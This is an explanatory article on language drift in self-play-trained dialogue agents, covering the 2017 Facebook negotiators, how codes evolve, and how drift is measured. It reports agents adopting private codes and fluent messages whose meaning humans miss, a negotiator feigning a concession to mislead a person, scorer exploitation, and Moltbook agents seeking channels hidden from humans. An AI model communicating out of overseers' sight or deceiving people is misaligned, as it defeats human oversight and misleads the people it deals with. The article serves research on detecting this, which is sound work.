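# Language drift in dialogue agents trained by self-play, and how to keep them speaking human language

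## Training a negotiating agent by imitation and then by self-play

Language drift occurs when a dialogue agent, a program that converses in text, moves away from the human language in its first training data, either in its wording or in what its words mean. It is a known hazard of a common two-stage training method. Researchers first train the agent to predict what people wrote in recorded conversations. They then have it converse with a copy of itself, score the outcome, and adjust the agent to make good outcomes more frequent. This second stage, called self-play, usually makes the agent better at its task, but it can also leave the agent writing English that no person can follow, or ordinary English sentences that only its training partner interprets correctly.

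The best-known case is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built agents that bargain over a handful of objects.

### The item-division game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and must divide it between them. Each player has a private list of randomly drawn values, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the two can never both score 10. They write to each other in free-form English until one of them marks that they have a deal. Each then separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the total value of the items they won. Otherwise, both score zero. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

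In one published negotiation, a person and a fully trained agent divided one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The book was worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The agent offered the balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The agent replied, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat." The person asked whether that meant getting all the balls, the agent confirmed it, and they agreed to the deal. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. Both did better than they would have under the person's proposal, which would have given the agent 4 and the person 3.

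Researchers in this field call the agent that writes a message the sender and the agent that must act on it the receiver. In the bargaining game, the players swap these roles at every turn. At the end, both are receivers of the whole conversation, because each must work out from it what the deal was, and if either misreads it, both end up with nothing.

Lewis and colleagues collected training data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. They collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios and set aside 252 scenarios for testing. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. People reached agreement in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 points on average.

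### Stage one: imitation

Imitation training, also called supervised training, means training a model to predict what humans wrote in recorded examples. Lewis and colleagues turned each dialogue into two examples, one from each player's side, with markers to separate the messages that player wrote from those the player read. The model receives six numbers (the count and the value of each type of item) and then goes through the conversation a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. A further component looks back over the finished conversation and predicts the recorded deal. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make this quantity as small as possible:

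loss = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, values) − 0.5 × Σ log p(deal | whole dialogue, values)

The first sum is large when the model gave low probability to the words people used, and the second is large when it gave low probability to the deal they recorded. Neither sum includes points.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well such a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p per word, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better. The imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 on human messages from the test scenarios, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely words at each step. That is very low for English, but people negotiating over a few items don't say many different things.

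The resulting agents wrote fluently. When two of them talked to each other, 76% of their messages were word-for-word repeats of messages in the training data, and Lewis and colleagues judged that most of the rest were good English when read on their own.

The agents trained by imitation negotiated poorly. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, in *Deal of No Deal?*, Mike Lewis's undated Stanford slides on the project, give the example of an agent that answers "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!" Part of the reason is that there are few ways to word an acceptance and many ways to word a counter-offer, so each acceptance gets a high probability while the counter-offers divide the rest. A model that writes likely messages will therefore accept too often, whatever the items are worth to it, and these agents had no training signal that accepting was a bad idea.

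### Stage two: reward for the deal

The task reward is the score for a conversation's outcome, which here is the value of the items an agent won. In the second stage, two agents that both start from the imitation model negotiate with each other, and a learning rule uses the reward to change how they write.

The rule Lewis and colleagues used is REINFORCE, the simplest member of a family known as policy gradients. It raises the probability of the words an agent used in conversations that scored above average and lowers it for words from conversations that scored below. For a word at position t in a conversation of length T, the strength of the push is

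R = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of scores so far, and γ is a discount set at 0.95. Suppose the average stands at 6 and the agent has just scored 9. Its last word gets a push of +3. A word twenty places earlier gets about +1.1, and the opening word of a fifty-word conversation, about the average length in the human data, gets about +0.2. Had the agent scored 3, the same words would have received the same pushes downwards. As Facebook explained in the blog post that announced the work on 14 June 2017, the reward passes back through every word the agent produced.

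The rule does not distinguish the words that earned the points from the rest, so a clumsy phrase in a profitable conversation becomes more probable along with the offer that made the profit. Such accidents may average out, but only over many conversations. Because r counts only points, a message in perfect English and a string of stray words receive the same credit if they lead to the same deal.

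This model uses the same parameters to read and write, so an update that changes how an agent writes also changes how it reads. When both agents are learning, each has a partner whose reading and writing are both changing.

Researchers often measure how far reward training has moved a model from its starting point using KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, they have the new model write text, then average the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave each word and the probability the original model would have given. The result is zero if the two models always assign the same probabilities. If the original model gave each of two words a 50% probability and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence at that point is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The 2017 training did not use KL divergence, but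 many later methods use it as a penalty to keep the new model close to the original.

### What happened when both copies kept learning

In their early experiments the researchers rewarded the agents only for the deal and let both copies learn. They describe the result in one sentence of the paper, writing that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The Stanford slides show the dialogue. One agent opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" until the message breaks off. The first agent continues with "you i everything else" and more full stops, and the second sends nearly the same line as before, with "a ball" in place of "zero". A few messages later the first agent sends only a single "i" and full stops.

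The Atlantic published a longer version of the exchange in June 2017, which Nextgov reprinted as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). This version contains twelve messages, six from each agent. The second agent's messages all follow one template, varying only in the length of the ending and in what follows "balls have", which is "zero", "a ball" or "0". Several of them end on a dangling "to", which seems more likely to result from a limit on message length than from a decision to stop. The agents still use the words of the bargaining game but have lost most of the grammar that joined them into offers.

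It is harder to tell whether the messages still meant something. Dhruv Batra of Georgia Tech, one of the paper's authors, suggested at the time that if one agent writes "the" five times, the other could take it as a request for five copies of an item (interview with Fast Co. Design, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes). He offered this as an illustration of how a code might work, not as a decoding of the transcript, but it has since been treated as one. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates the line "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

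The translation could be right, but readers cannot check its counts because the published transcript omits the pool, the values and the deals that the two agents recorded. It depends on counting the three i's after "can" and ignoring the two before it. By the same method, a later line, "you i i i i i everything else", would claim five items from a pool of five to seven, which is also possible. A proper test would add or remove an "i" and see whether the receiver's recorded deal changed by one item, but none of the researchers' accounts contains such a test. Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* quotes Batra as saying that nobody is bilingual in AI and human languages.

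There is some evidence that the exchanges were not pure noise. A spokesperson for the laboratory told The Atlantic that conversations like this one "sometimes still led to successful negotiations", but gave no success rate. Matching deals are also limited evidence of communication, because two agents that had both settled into the same habitual split would record them without using each other's messages. Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense" the agents had a simple language that was hard for people to understand. His claim is modest, and he was in a better position to know than anyone who has only seen the transcript.

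Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, was more doubtful. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he compared the text to the way Google Translate then malfunctioned when people fed it nonsense. He allowed that one may call the agents' system a "language" in the loose sense of "machine language". His answer to whether it was like a new kind of human language, such as a future version of English, was "Probably not, though there's not enough information available to tell." He added that it was unclear whether the process yields word, phrase and sentence structures like those of human languages. That still seems right. The agents' English decayed, and some of the decayed conversations ended in deals, but nobody has established that this transcript carried even a simple secret code.

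Self-play could also fail even when the agents wrote clear English. In another exchange from the slides, the two agents keep demanding the same hats from each other and make no progress. The Atlantic's source also mentioned cases where, after adjustments to the model, the conversation stayed readable but the bargaining was bad.

Lewis and colleagues trained the published agents with one partner frozen and imitation updates mixed back in, and most of the people who then negotiated with the agents did not notice that they were dealing with a machine. A smaller problem remained in the strongest agents, which also simulated possible continuations of the conversation before choosing a message. They often began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, as with the "Ok" in the negotiation over the book and the hat. Human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suspect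 the model had learned from the human data that "I agree" tends to come near the end of a conversation and is seldom followed by further bargaining. If so, the agents still spelled and placed the phrase as people do, but no longer used it to signal agreement.

### The shutdown story

Facebook's June blog post mentioned the divergence from human language only in passing, as the reason for freezing one partner. Most people who have heard of this experiment, though, were wrongly told that Facebook switched off two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Atlantic printed the transcript later in June, and Fast Co. Design ran a fairly sober account in mid-July. By the end of July, British and Australian outlets were treating the story as an emergency. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut the robots down, and according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing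 chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over. The Register itself said the bots were "hardly speaking in a language, let alone developing one".

In a post on 31 July, quoted by Business Standard (2017), Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that, by the headlines' standard, AI researchers shut down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. David Emery's fact-check for Snopes on 1 August quoted Lewis: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis did confirm one part of the story, that the team had stopped the experiments in which the agents drifted away from English. Those experiments were not producing agents that could negotiate with people, which was the team's aim, so it changed the training and continued the project.

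The story resurfaced in early 2026, when some agents on Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents may post, appeared to ask for private channels away from human readers. Kahn, who spoke to Batra about the resemblance, notes that the mechanisms differ. The Moltbook agents ran on models whose parameters no longer changed, and they were likely to write requests for privacy because their training data contained so much science fiction, so many human forum posts and, Batra supposes, the press coverage of 2017. The Facebook agents were still in training, and their wording changed because a reward was altering their parameters after every conversation.

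## Why reward pulls the wording away from English

### Every shared code can earn the same score

Suppose a sender uses one of three words, "book", "hat" or "ball", to name the item it wants. There are six ways to pair the words with the items, and only one matches English. In another, "book" means the hat, "hat" means the ball and "ball" means the book. A receiver that is also learning can learn to read any of the six correctly, so all six can earn the full score and the task reward does not favour English.

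This changes if the receiver always reads the words as English, because the sender then loses points for every word it misuses. The English pairing gets all three items right, the three pairings that swap two words get one right, and the remaining two get none right.

Researchers call games of this kind Lewis games, after the philosopher David Lewis, who described them in *Convention* (1969). *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses one in which objects have five properties, each with five possible values, and the sender has a word for every value. There are about 1.6 × 10^25 ways to pair the 25 words with the 25 values. The agents started out knowing one fixed code with about 65% accuracy. Reward training improved their use of that code, but it improved the task score more, which means the receiver was correctly identifying some properties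 from words that were wrong in the original code.

Agents that start from English are closest to an English solution, but the reward doesn't keep them there. They still misunderstand each other after imitation training, and there is usually more than one way to fix a misunderstanding. If the receiver sometimes takes "hat" to mean the ball, it could learn to read the word properly, or the two agents could settle on "hat" for the ball and find another word for the hat. Both fixes raise the score, so the agents, as Lu and colleagues write, "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

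Competition doesn't give agents a reason to prefer English, though it may give them reason to hide what the items are worth to them. Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and a sound strategy doesn't depend on the opponent understanding it. Bargainers also compete, but both score zero if they record different deals, so they have a common interest in reading each other's offers correctly. They can do so without using words in their English senses. If any two bargaining agents both swap "hat" and "ball" in what they write and how they read, they will reach the same deals and score the same points as before.

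### Co-adaptation

Two agents co-adapt when they adjust to each other until they succeed using messages that outsiders cannot follow. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example of the same problem without language, in which robots must swerve to avoid a collision. Self-play settles at random on left or right, and either works for robots that trained together, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the difficulty as "multiple equivalent but mutually incompatible optimal joint policies".

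Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured co-adaptation in a game. A speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, and the speaker must describe one so that the listener can pick it out. When the speaker learned from reward alone, with no English to start from, the listener trained with it chose correctly 98% of the time on the harder pairs of scenes. Human listeners chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

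People couldn't understand that code, but agents can also co-adapt when their messages are fluent. In a further experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When reward training could change only how the speaker chose a caption, human listeners scored 92% and the trained listener scored 88%. When it could also change how both agents processed the images, the trained listener rose to 96% and the humans fell to 88%.

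In one of these games the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was the target, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence may have come to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target image has darker pixels, but they did not establish which. The message was grammatical and true, so checking for either would have found nothing wrong.

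### One score for every word

Under the 2017 learning rule, how strongly a word is reinforced depends only on the final score and the word's position. If an agent scores 8 when its running average is 5.5, the last word gets +2.5 and, with a discount of 0.95, a word ten places earlier gets about +1.5. The earlier word gets the same amount whether it helped the agent win the hat or was a stray second "the".

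Reward training doesn't steadily teach agents to write stray words. Suppose half of all conversations score 8 and half score 3, and ignore the discount. Each word is pushed by the score minus the average of 5.5. A "the" with no effect on the partner appears equally often in both halves, so its pushes of +2.5 and −2.5 cancel on average. If a word makes offers clearer, so that 60% of the conversations containing it score 8, its average push is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = +0.5, and training will make it more common.

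The useless word still moves because its pushes cancel exactly only over an unlimited number of conversations. Lewis and colleagues trained on 4,086 simulated ones. A word that appears in one conversation in a hundred would get about 41 pushes, and by chance their average would typically be about 0.4 away from zero, nearly as large as the push on the useful word. The reward does nothing to return the useless word to its usual frequency in English, so it drifts at random, while words that help the partner move in a consistent direction. This difference is less clear in a real network, where words share parameters, so a push on a useful word can also move others.

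Crude credit assignment makes drift noisier, but drift can occur without it. Lu and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes the receiver's error back through the message, which gives the sender an estimate of how each word affected the result. When they used it to train agents that translate French into German by way of English, the English still drifted.

### What shapes the drifted text

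The relabelling argument explains why agents can leave English, but not why their text is so often clipped and repetitive. The explanation lies in what the agents are rewarded for. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used the same route from French to German, with one agent translating the French into English and another translating the English into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence.

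Much of English grammar, including function words such as "is" and "on", adds little to such a reward, because a receiver can recover most of "a child is sitting on a rock" from "child sit rock". Lee and colleagues measured how often the sender used a given kind of word or punctuation mark when the human translation contained it. For full stops and the "to" of infinitives, the figures were no higher than 36%, but both rose to at least 55% when the researchers added a reward for likely English. The figure for verbs rose only from 17% to 18%. The test counted only exact matches, so legitimate alternatives may explain much of the low figure for verbs. The loss of function words looks more like a direct effect of the reward. Common words in general also became rarer, and Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because they tell the receiver less about which sentence is meant.

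Repeating a word may increase the reward by giving the receiver another chance to read it. If a receiver missed a word one time in five, and a second copy gave it an independent chance, writing the word twice would cut the misses to one in 25. Neural networks' errors don't follow such a simple pattern, but Lee and colleagues allow that redundancy might help communication. On the development set, which is held back from training to check the models, their reward-trained sender used more distinct words overall than the original model (4,933 against 4,657) but fewer distinct words in each sentence (13.6 against 17.9).

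The reward also didn't penalize extra words, whereas people tire of writing and their readers lose patience. With no incentive to produce the symbol that ends a sentence, the sender tended to keep repeating the same word. Lee and colleagues had to cap each English message at the length of the French original, partly because very long messages made the translation scores hard to interpret.

Finally, the agents forget some of their English. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on a new task that doesn't use them, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Imitation training teaches a model far more English than a game about hats or pictures requires. Reward training then changes the same parameters, with no examples of ordinary English to correct the damage, so knowledge the game never uses can decay simply because it shares parameters with knowledge the game does use. Unlike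 relabelling, forgetting can happen even when the agents gain nothing from the change. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute drift in their fine-tuned captioning model to this process.

Self-play also works against drift, because an agent trained this way can only reinforce what it already sometimes writes. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. They prove that rewarding correct answers alone places no upper limit on drift, but they expect little drift where the original model can nearly do the task already. They hypothesise that wording drifts when the model has to discover new behaviour, and their experiments with small models are consistent with this.

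### Codes built from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied what reward produces when agents start with no human language. An answerer sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes, which makes 64 possible objects. A questioner cannot see the object but is told which two attributes to report, such as colour and shape. They communicate with symbols that have no meaning at the start. The questioner sends one symbol, the answerer replies with one, and they repeat this once. Both then receive +1 if the questioner names both attributes correctly and −10 if it doesn't.

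Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three sets of restrictions. The agents scored 100% on the training objects under all three.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier round | Both attributes right on new objects | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | Symbol pairs that stand for whole objects |
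| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | Answers that have meaning only as a pair |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | A consistent answer symbol for each attribute value |

With 64 symbols each, the agents built a codebook. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Some objects had several entries. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a filled red triangle. The agents had no agreed entry for an object they had never seen.

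The questioner used its first symbol to tell the answerer which two attributes it wanted, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible combinations of values. Neither answer meant anything alone, and the same symbol stood for different attributes in different tasks. Three question symbols and twelve answer symbols would have been enough for a language with one question for each attribute and one answer for each value, but the agents didn't develop one.

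Only the tightest restrictions produced a regular code. The answerer had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds, so it could no longer make a symbol's meaning depend on the round. The questioner now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. A reply of 1 meant a triangle after Y and blue after X. Kottur and colleagues shrank the vocabulary and removed the memory together, so their result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

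All three codes earned full reward in training, so the reward could not have selected the regular one. The agents developed it because the channel was limited, and it still wasn't English, since its symbols were as arbitrary as before. Agents that start from English usually have thousands of words and remember the whole conversation. In those respects they are more like the agents that built a codebook than those that built a regular code.

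### Changes that look like drift

An agent's messages can move away from the human data because it has learned to say different things in ordinary English. Lewis and colleagues found that reward training raised their negotiator's perplexity on human test messages from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86. They warn that this need not mean worse language, because the increase may come from different decisions about what to say. For instance, an agent that has learned to refuse bad offers will assign a lower probability to a human message that accepts one. The strongest version of the agent negotiated for longer with people, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. The reward-driven agents also tended to rephrase the same demand each turn, but their words kept their meaning.

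Deceit also depends on words keeping their ordinary meanings. In one negotiation the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at nothing. It offered the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books as though this were a concession, took both hats and scored 10. The tactic relied on the person reading the first offer as a real request for the books. One way to tell such behaviour from drift is to show the messages to a reader who took no part in the training. That reader will understand a stubborn demand or a misleading offer as the training partner does, but will misread a message whose meaning has drifted.

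A text generator can also break down, or learn to exploit a flaw in an automatic scorer. Sullivan and Koller mention models that learned to repeat a single token because a sentiment detection program scored it highly. They exclude such cases from their analysis and use "drift" only for new but internally coherent uses of language.

Repetition alone doesn't show which of these has happened. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, one fine-tuned speaker produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word, but its messages still carried information. Its training partner picked the right image 82% of the time, slightly more often than with fluent captions from the original model. People picked the right image 62% of the time, so they could use less of that information than the partner could.

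## Measuring how far the language has drifted

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, as when one of their speakers described a camping scene with "mike is jenny on the the tent". Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree", which the researchers interpreted as using "tree" to mean the ground. In pragmatic drift, the training partner and a person interpret the same message differently. For example, "Mike has a hat" was true of both scenes but still led the partner to the right one. Lu and colleagues call this functional drift and describe it as language that leads to unexpected actions, such as a different trade from the one the agent has just agreed to.

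A single odd sentence is weak evidence of semantic drift. The speaker that said the tent was in the tree chose among captions from a model that reward training could not change, so the sentence may have been an ordinary captioning mistake. To show that a word has changed its meaning, researchers need to find the agent using it repeatedly in the new sense and check that the agent did not use it that way before reward training.

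### The translation game

Lee and colleagues designed their French-to-German task, the translation game, to make drift measurable. The sender translates French into English, and the receiver translates that English into German. Both were first trained on translated TED talks. Reward training then used Multi30k, a set of 30,000 images, each captioned in French, English and German.

The agents trained only on the French and German captions, and their reward depended only on the German. The researchers kept the English captions to compare with what the sender wrote. The game also keeps the content fixed, because a translator has the same French sentence to convey before and after training, whereas a negotiator may learn to make different offers.

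The comparison uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference, with a deduction if the translation is too short. German BLEU measures success at the task, and a fall in English BLEU measures drift.

### Diagnosing an unconstrained run

When Lee and colleagues trained the agents only on the German reward, German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Judged only by German BLEU, the task score, the training would have looked successful.

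Most of the gain in German BLEU did not require changing the English. In a control run, Lee and colleagues kept the sender fixed and trained only the receiver. German BLEU reached 22.37, and English BLEU stayed at 27.18. Training the sender too raised German BLEU by about two more points but lowered English BLEU by almost fifteen.

The messages are damaged in both structure and meaning. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The receiver still produced German for an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The sender often dropped function words. Even determiners, such as "the", appeared only 57% of the time when the human translation contained them. But Lee and colleagues give no such figures for the sender before reward training, so it is unclear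 how much of this came from that training.

In one run, the sender used "punk" to mean a child. The human translations of 35 captions in the development set contained "child", and the sender wrote "punk" for 15 of those captions. No training example linked the two words, so the agents must have learned this meaning during reward training. The receiver had learned it too. Given "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", it wrote a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock.

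The receiver did less well with "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", which stood for a toddler eating a snack at a table. Its German output described a child sitting at a table and reading a book. The book was presumably a guess based on what children do in other captions. If so, some of the German score came from the receiver's knowledge of captions rather than from the messages.

### What the automatic measures register

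Lu and colleagues repeated the game with a different learning rule and reported several measures side by side. The last column comes from runs in which they capped the length of the English messages.

| Measure | Before reward training | Reward only | Reward only, length capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BLEU | 15.7 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| English BLEU | 29.4 | 14.5 | 23.4 |
| NLL of the messages | 2.49 | 5.33 | 5.04 |
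| Correct image retrieved from the message | 21.9% | 9.7% | 18.9% |

**BLEU against references** falls when either grammar or content goes wrong, but it does not show which. It is also sensitive to length, because it counts each extra word or full stop in an overlong message as an error. Capping message length recovered nine points of English BLEU, although the task score and the NLL hardly moved. English BLEU scores are therefore comparable only between runs with the same length rule.

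BLEU also penalizes harmless rewording. Suppose the reference is "a child is sitting on a rock". In "a punk sitting on a rock", five of the six words and three of the five word pairs match. In "a kid sits on a rock", only four words and two pairs match, so the paraphrase scores lower than the sentence with the wrong meaning.

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** measures how unlikely the messages are under a language model that was not used to train the agents. It is usually the logarithm of that model's perplexity on the messages. The measure needs no human reference, and it rises sharply when grammar breaks down. But it does not take the intended meaning into account. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that should report two elephants and a lion but writes "democracy is a political system". The score also depends on the outside model's training data, so captions may have a high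 NLL under a model trained on encyclopedia articles. If the training reward includes a language model's score, a low NLL is no longer independent evidence of good English.

**The likelihood of human text under the trained agent** reverses this test. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) give the trained sender a French caption and measure how much probability it assigns to the human English translation. Lewis and colleagues used the same type of measure when they reported their negotiator's perplexity on human messages. Such measures show whether the agent could still produce what people write, but not what it actually produces.

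A sender that writes normal English half the time and gibberish the other half gives each human sentence half its former probability. That adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sentence's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is only 0.06 per word for a twelve-word caption. An outside language model would assign the gibberish a very low probability. But if a sender wrote "a man is standing" for every picture, the outside model would give its captions a low NLL, even though the sender would score very poorly on human text. The measures have also disagreed in practice. In the same paper, Lu and colleagues found that one remedy for drift kept English BLEU high, but the sender assigned much lower probability to human translations than it did under another remedy.

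**Image retrieval** tests whether a message conveys what is in the image. A separately trained model reads the message and tries to pick the matching image from a set of 20, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Clipped grammar may barely lower the score, since "child sit rock" could still identify the picture. In Lu and colleagues' runs, even the original sender's messages retrieved the right image only 21.9% of the time. Evaluators should run human captions through the same model to see how high a score is possible.

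**Word-frequency curves** compare how often the agent and people use their most common word, their second most common, and so on. Lee and colleagues found that reward training made common words rarer, which flattened the curve. Distinct tokens also fell from 85% to 56% of all tokens on the TED talks. But the researchers ranked the agent's words and people's words separately, so the curve doesn't show which word holds each rank. If two agents swapped "hat" and "ball" in every message, the curve would stay the same. A list of the words whose frequency has changed most is more useful for finding a case like "punk".

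People can also judge the text, but if they see only the translation and not the source, they mostly rate its grammar. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations from French. The original sender beat the reward-only sender in 84% of comparisons when the judges saw only the English, and in 75% when they also saw the French. Against a sender that had kept training on human translations, the original won 69% of comparisons on the English alone but only 40% when the judges also saw the French, though the 40% result could be chance (p = 0.18).

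### Different wording or different content

Outside the translation game, higher perplexity may reflect new content rather than drift, as Lewis and colleagues warned about their negotiator. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) give the same warning in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, where they trained a questioner to identify a secret image by asking about it. They measured its perplexity under a model of human questions about everyday photographs, but their tests included close-up pictures of birds, which call for questions that people rarely ask about everyday scenes.

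Lazaridou and colleagues used reward to train a speaker to choose among captions written by a frozen captioning model. An outside language model gave the speaker's choices an average log probability of −10.02, compared with −8.63 for the captioning model's most likely captions. By this measure the speaker had drifted, but the captioning model had not changed, and people understood the speaker better, picking the right one of two scenes 86% of the time, up from 78%. The speaker had learned to prefer captions that told the scenes apart, such as "jenny is wearing a funny hat", and specific statements tend to be less probable than general ones.

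In a dialogue task, evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing messages that serve the same purpose. If a negotiating agent has learned to refuse more offers, they should compare its refusals with human refusals rather than with all human messages. Someone has to label the purpose of each message, which is slow, and the labels become unreliable as the text gets harder to read.

### Success with a new partner

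Replacing the training partner reveals conventions that text measures cannot detect. Lazaridou and colleagues used a listener trained on human captions and then frozen. With the speaker that repeated "camping", the training partner chose correctly 82% of the time, the frozen listener 63%, and people 62%. Across all the speakers, the frozen listener's scores predicted human scores, but the training partner's did not. The frozen listener's score for an individual speaker differed from the human score by up to nine points, so it is better for screening than for a final judgement.

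The gap between the training partner and people is a measure of pragmatic drift, but some of it may have existed before reward training. A better estimate is the change in the gap:

drift = (partner's success − people's success) after training − (the same difference) before training

With the original captioning model, the partner scored 77% and people scored 78%. After reward training, the partner scored 20 points higher than people, a shift of 21 points. The speaker's grammar had also collapsed, so this shift includes the effects of structural drift.

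If no frozen partner is available, an agent from another training run can take its place. Sullivan and Koller found that initially identical language models trained on the same task with different random seeds became less legible to one another. If two runs drift in different directions, pairing their agents will reveal the conventions private to each run, but not habits they share.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a similar test for single words. The method is to test agents on shared events, certify the terms on which their disagreement stays within a set limit, and repeat the test later to detect semantic drift. Two agents that both use "punk" for a child would pass, so to measure drift from human language, the test needs to include a person or a model trained only on human data.

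### What happened with human partners

The decisive test is whether people can use the agent's messages. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced an image-guessing game in which a questioner tries to identify a picture that only the answerer can see. The agents learned from human dialogues and then by self-play. Self-play raised the right image from roughly 1,000th place to roughly 500th in the questioner's ranking of about 10,000 images.

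Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, had people play the questioner. Each person read a caption of the secret image, asked the answerer nine questions, and clicked on pictures in a pool of similar ones until they found it. Each person played ten games, for a total of 560. In half of the games the answerer had been trained only by imitation, and in the other half it had also gone through self-play.

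Self-play training brought no visible gain when the answerer worked with people. They needed 7.19 guesses on average with the self-play answerer and 6.86 with the imitation-trained one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about the same on accuracy, fluency and understanding of questions.

This is weaker evidence of drift than it first appears. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran the game with agents as questioners:

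| Questioner | Guesses with imitation-trained answerer | Guesses with self-play answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent trained by self-play | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Nearly all the improvement in games between agents came from the questioner, which never played with a person. Agents needed at most 0.3 fewer guesses when paired with the self-play answerer. The averages for human partners were each uncertain by about half a guess either way, so the experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size even if all of it had carried over to people. The study found only that drifted agents did no better with people, but Lu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such agents perform poorly with them.

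The game may also have required little use of the dialogue. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt an imitation-trained version of the agents and replaced every word of the answers with a random one. After ten rounds, the questioner still ranked the right image above 91.7% of the others, compared with 92.6% when the answers were intact. When they scrambled the caption instead, the figure fell to 52.5%, about chance level. They did not test agents trained by self-play. Still, if a receiver can succeed without reading the messages, its score is a poor measure of drift, because the messages could decay without affecting it. Cogswell and colleagues left the caption out of their own game for this reason. They also tested their questioners with human answerers, and report that conventional reward training could make the questions unintelligible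 to people.

Lazaridou and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm in tests with human listeners, whose success fell by 16 points after reward training, with 400 judgements for each speaker. They mixed messages from different speakers within a session so that people could not get used to one speaker's habits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each player to ten games for a similar reason. A person who practises with a drifted agent may learn its code, and the test would then underestimate how hard the agent is for a newcomer to understand.

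### A checking procedure

Before reward training begins, researchers should set aside situations that the agents will never train on, along with human messages written for those situations. They should also save a frozen copy of the receiver and choose an outside language model. They should run every measure on the original agent and, where possible, on the human messages. Then they should scramble the messages and check whether the task score falls. If it barely changes, the receiver is not relying on the messages, and researchers should change the task.

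During training, log the following on the held-out situations:

- task score, message length and the share of repeated words;
- NLL of the messages, and the probability the agent gives to human text;
- a content score, such as image retrieval or BLEU against references;
- success with the training partner and with the frozen receiver;
- the words whose frequency has changed most, and the messages from the same few dozen situations each time, for someone to read.

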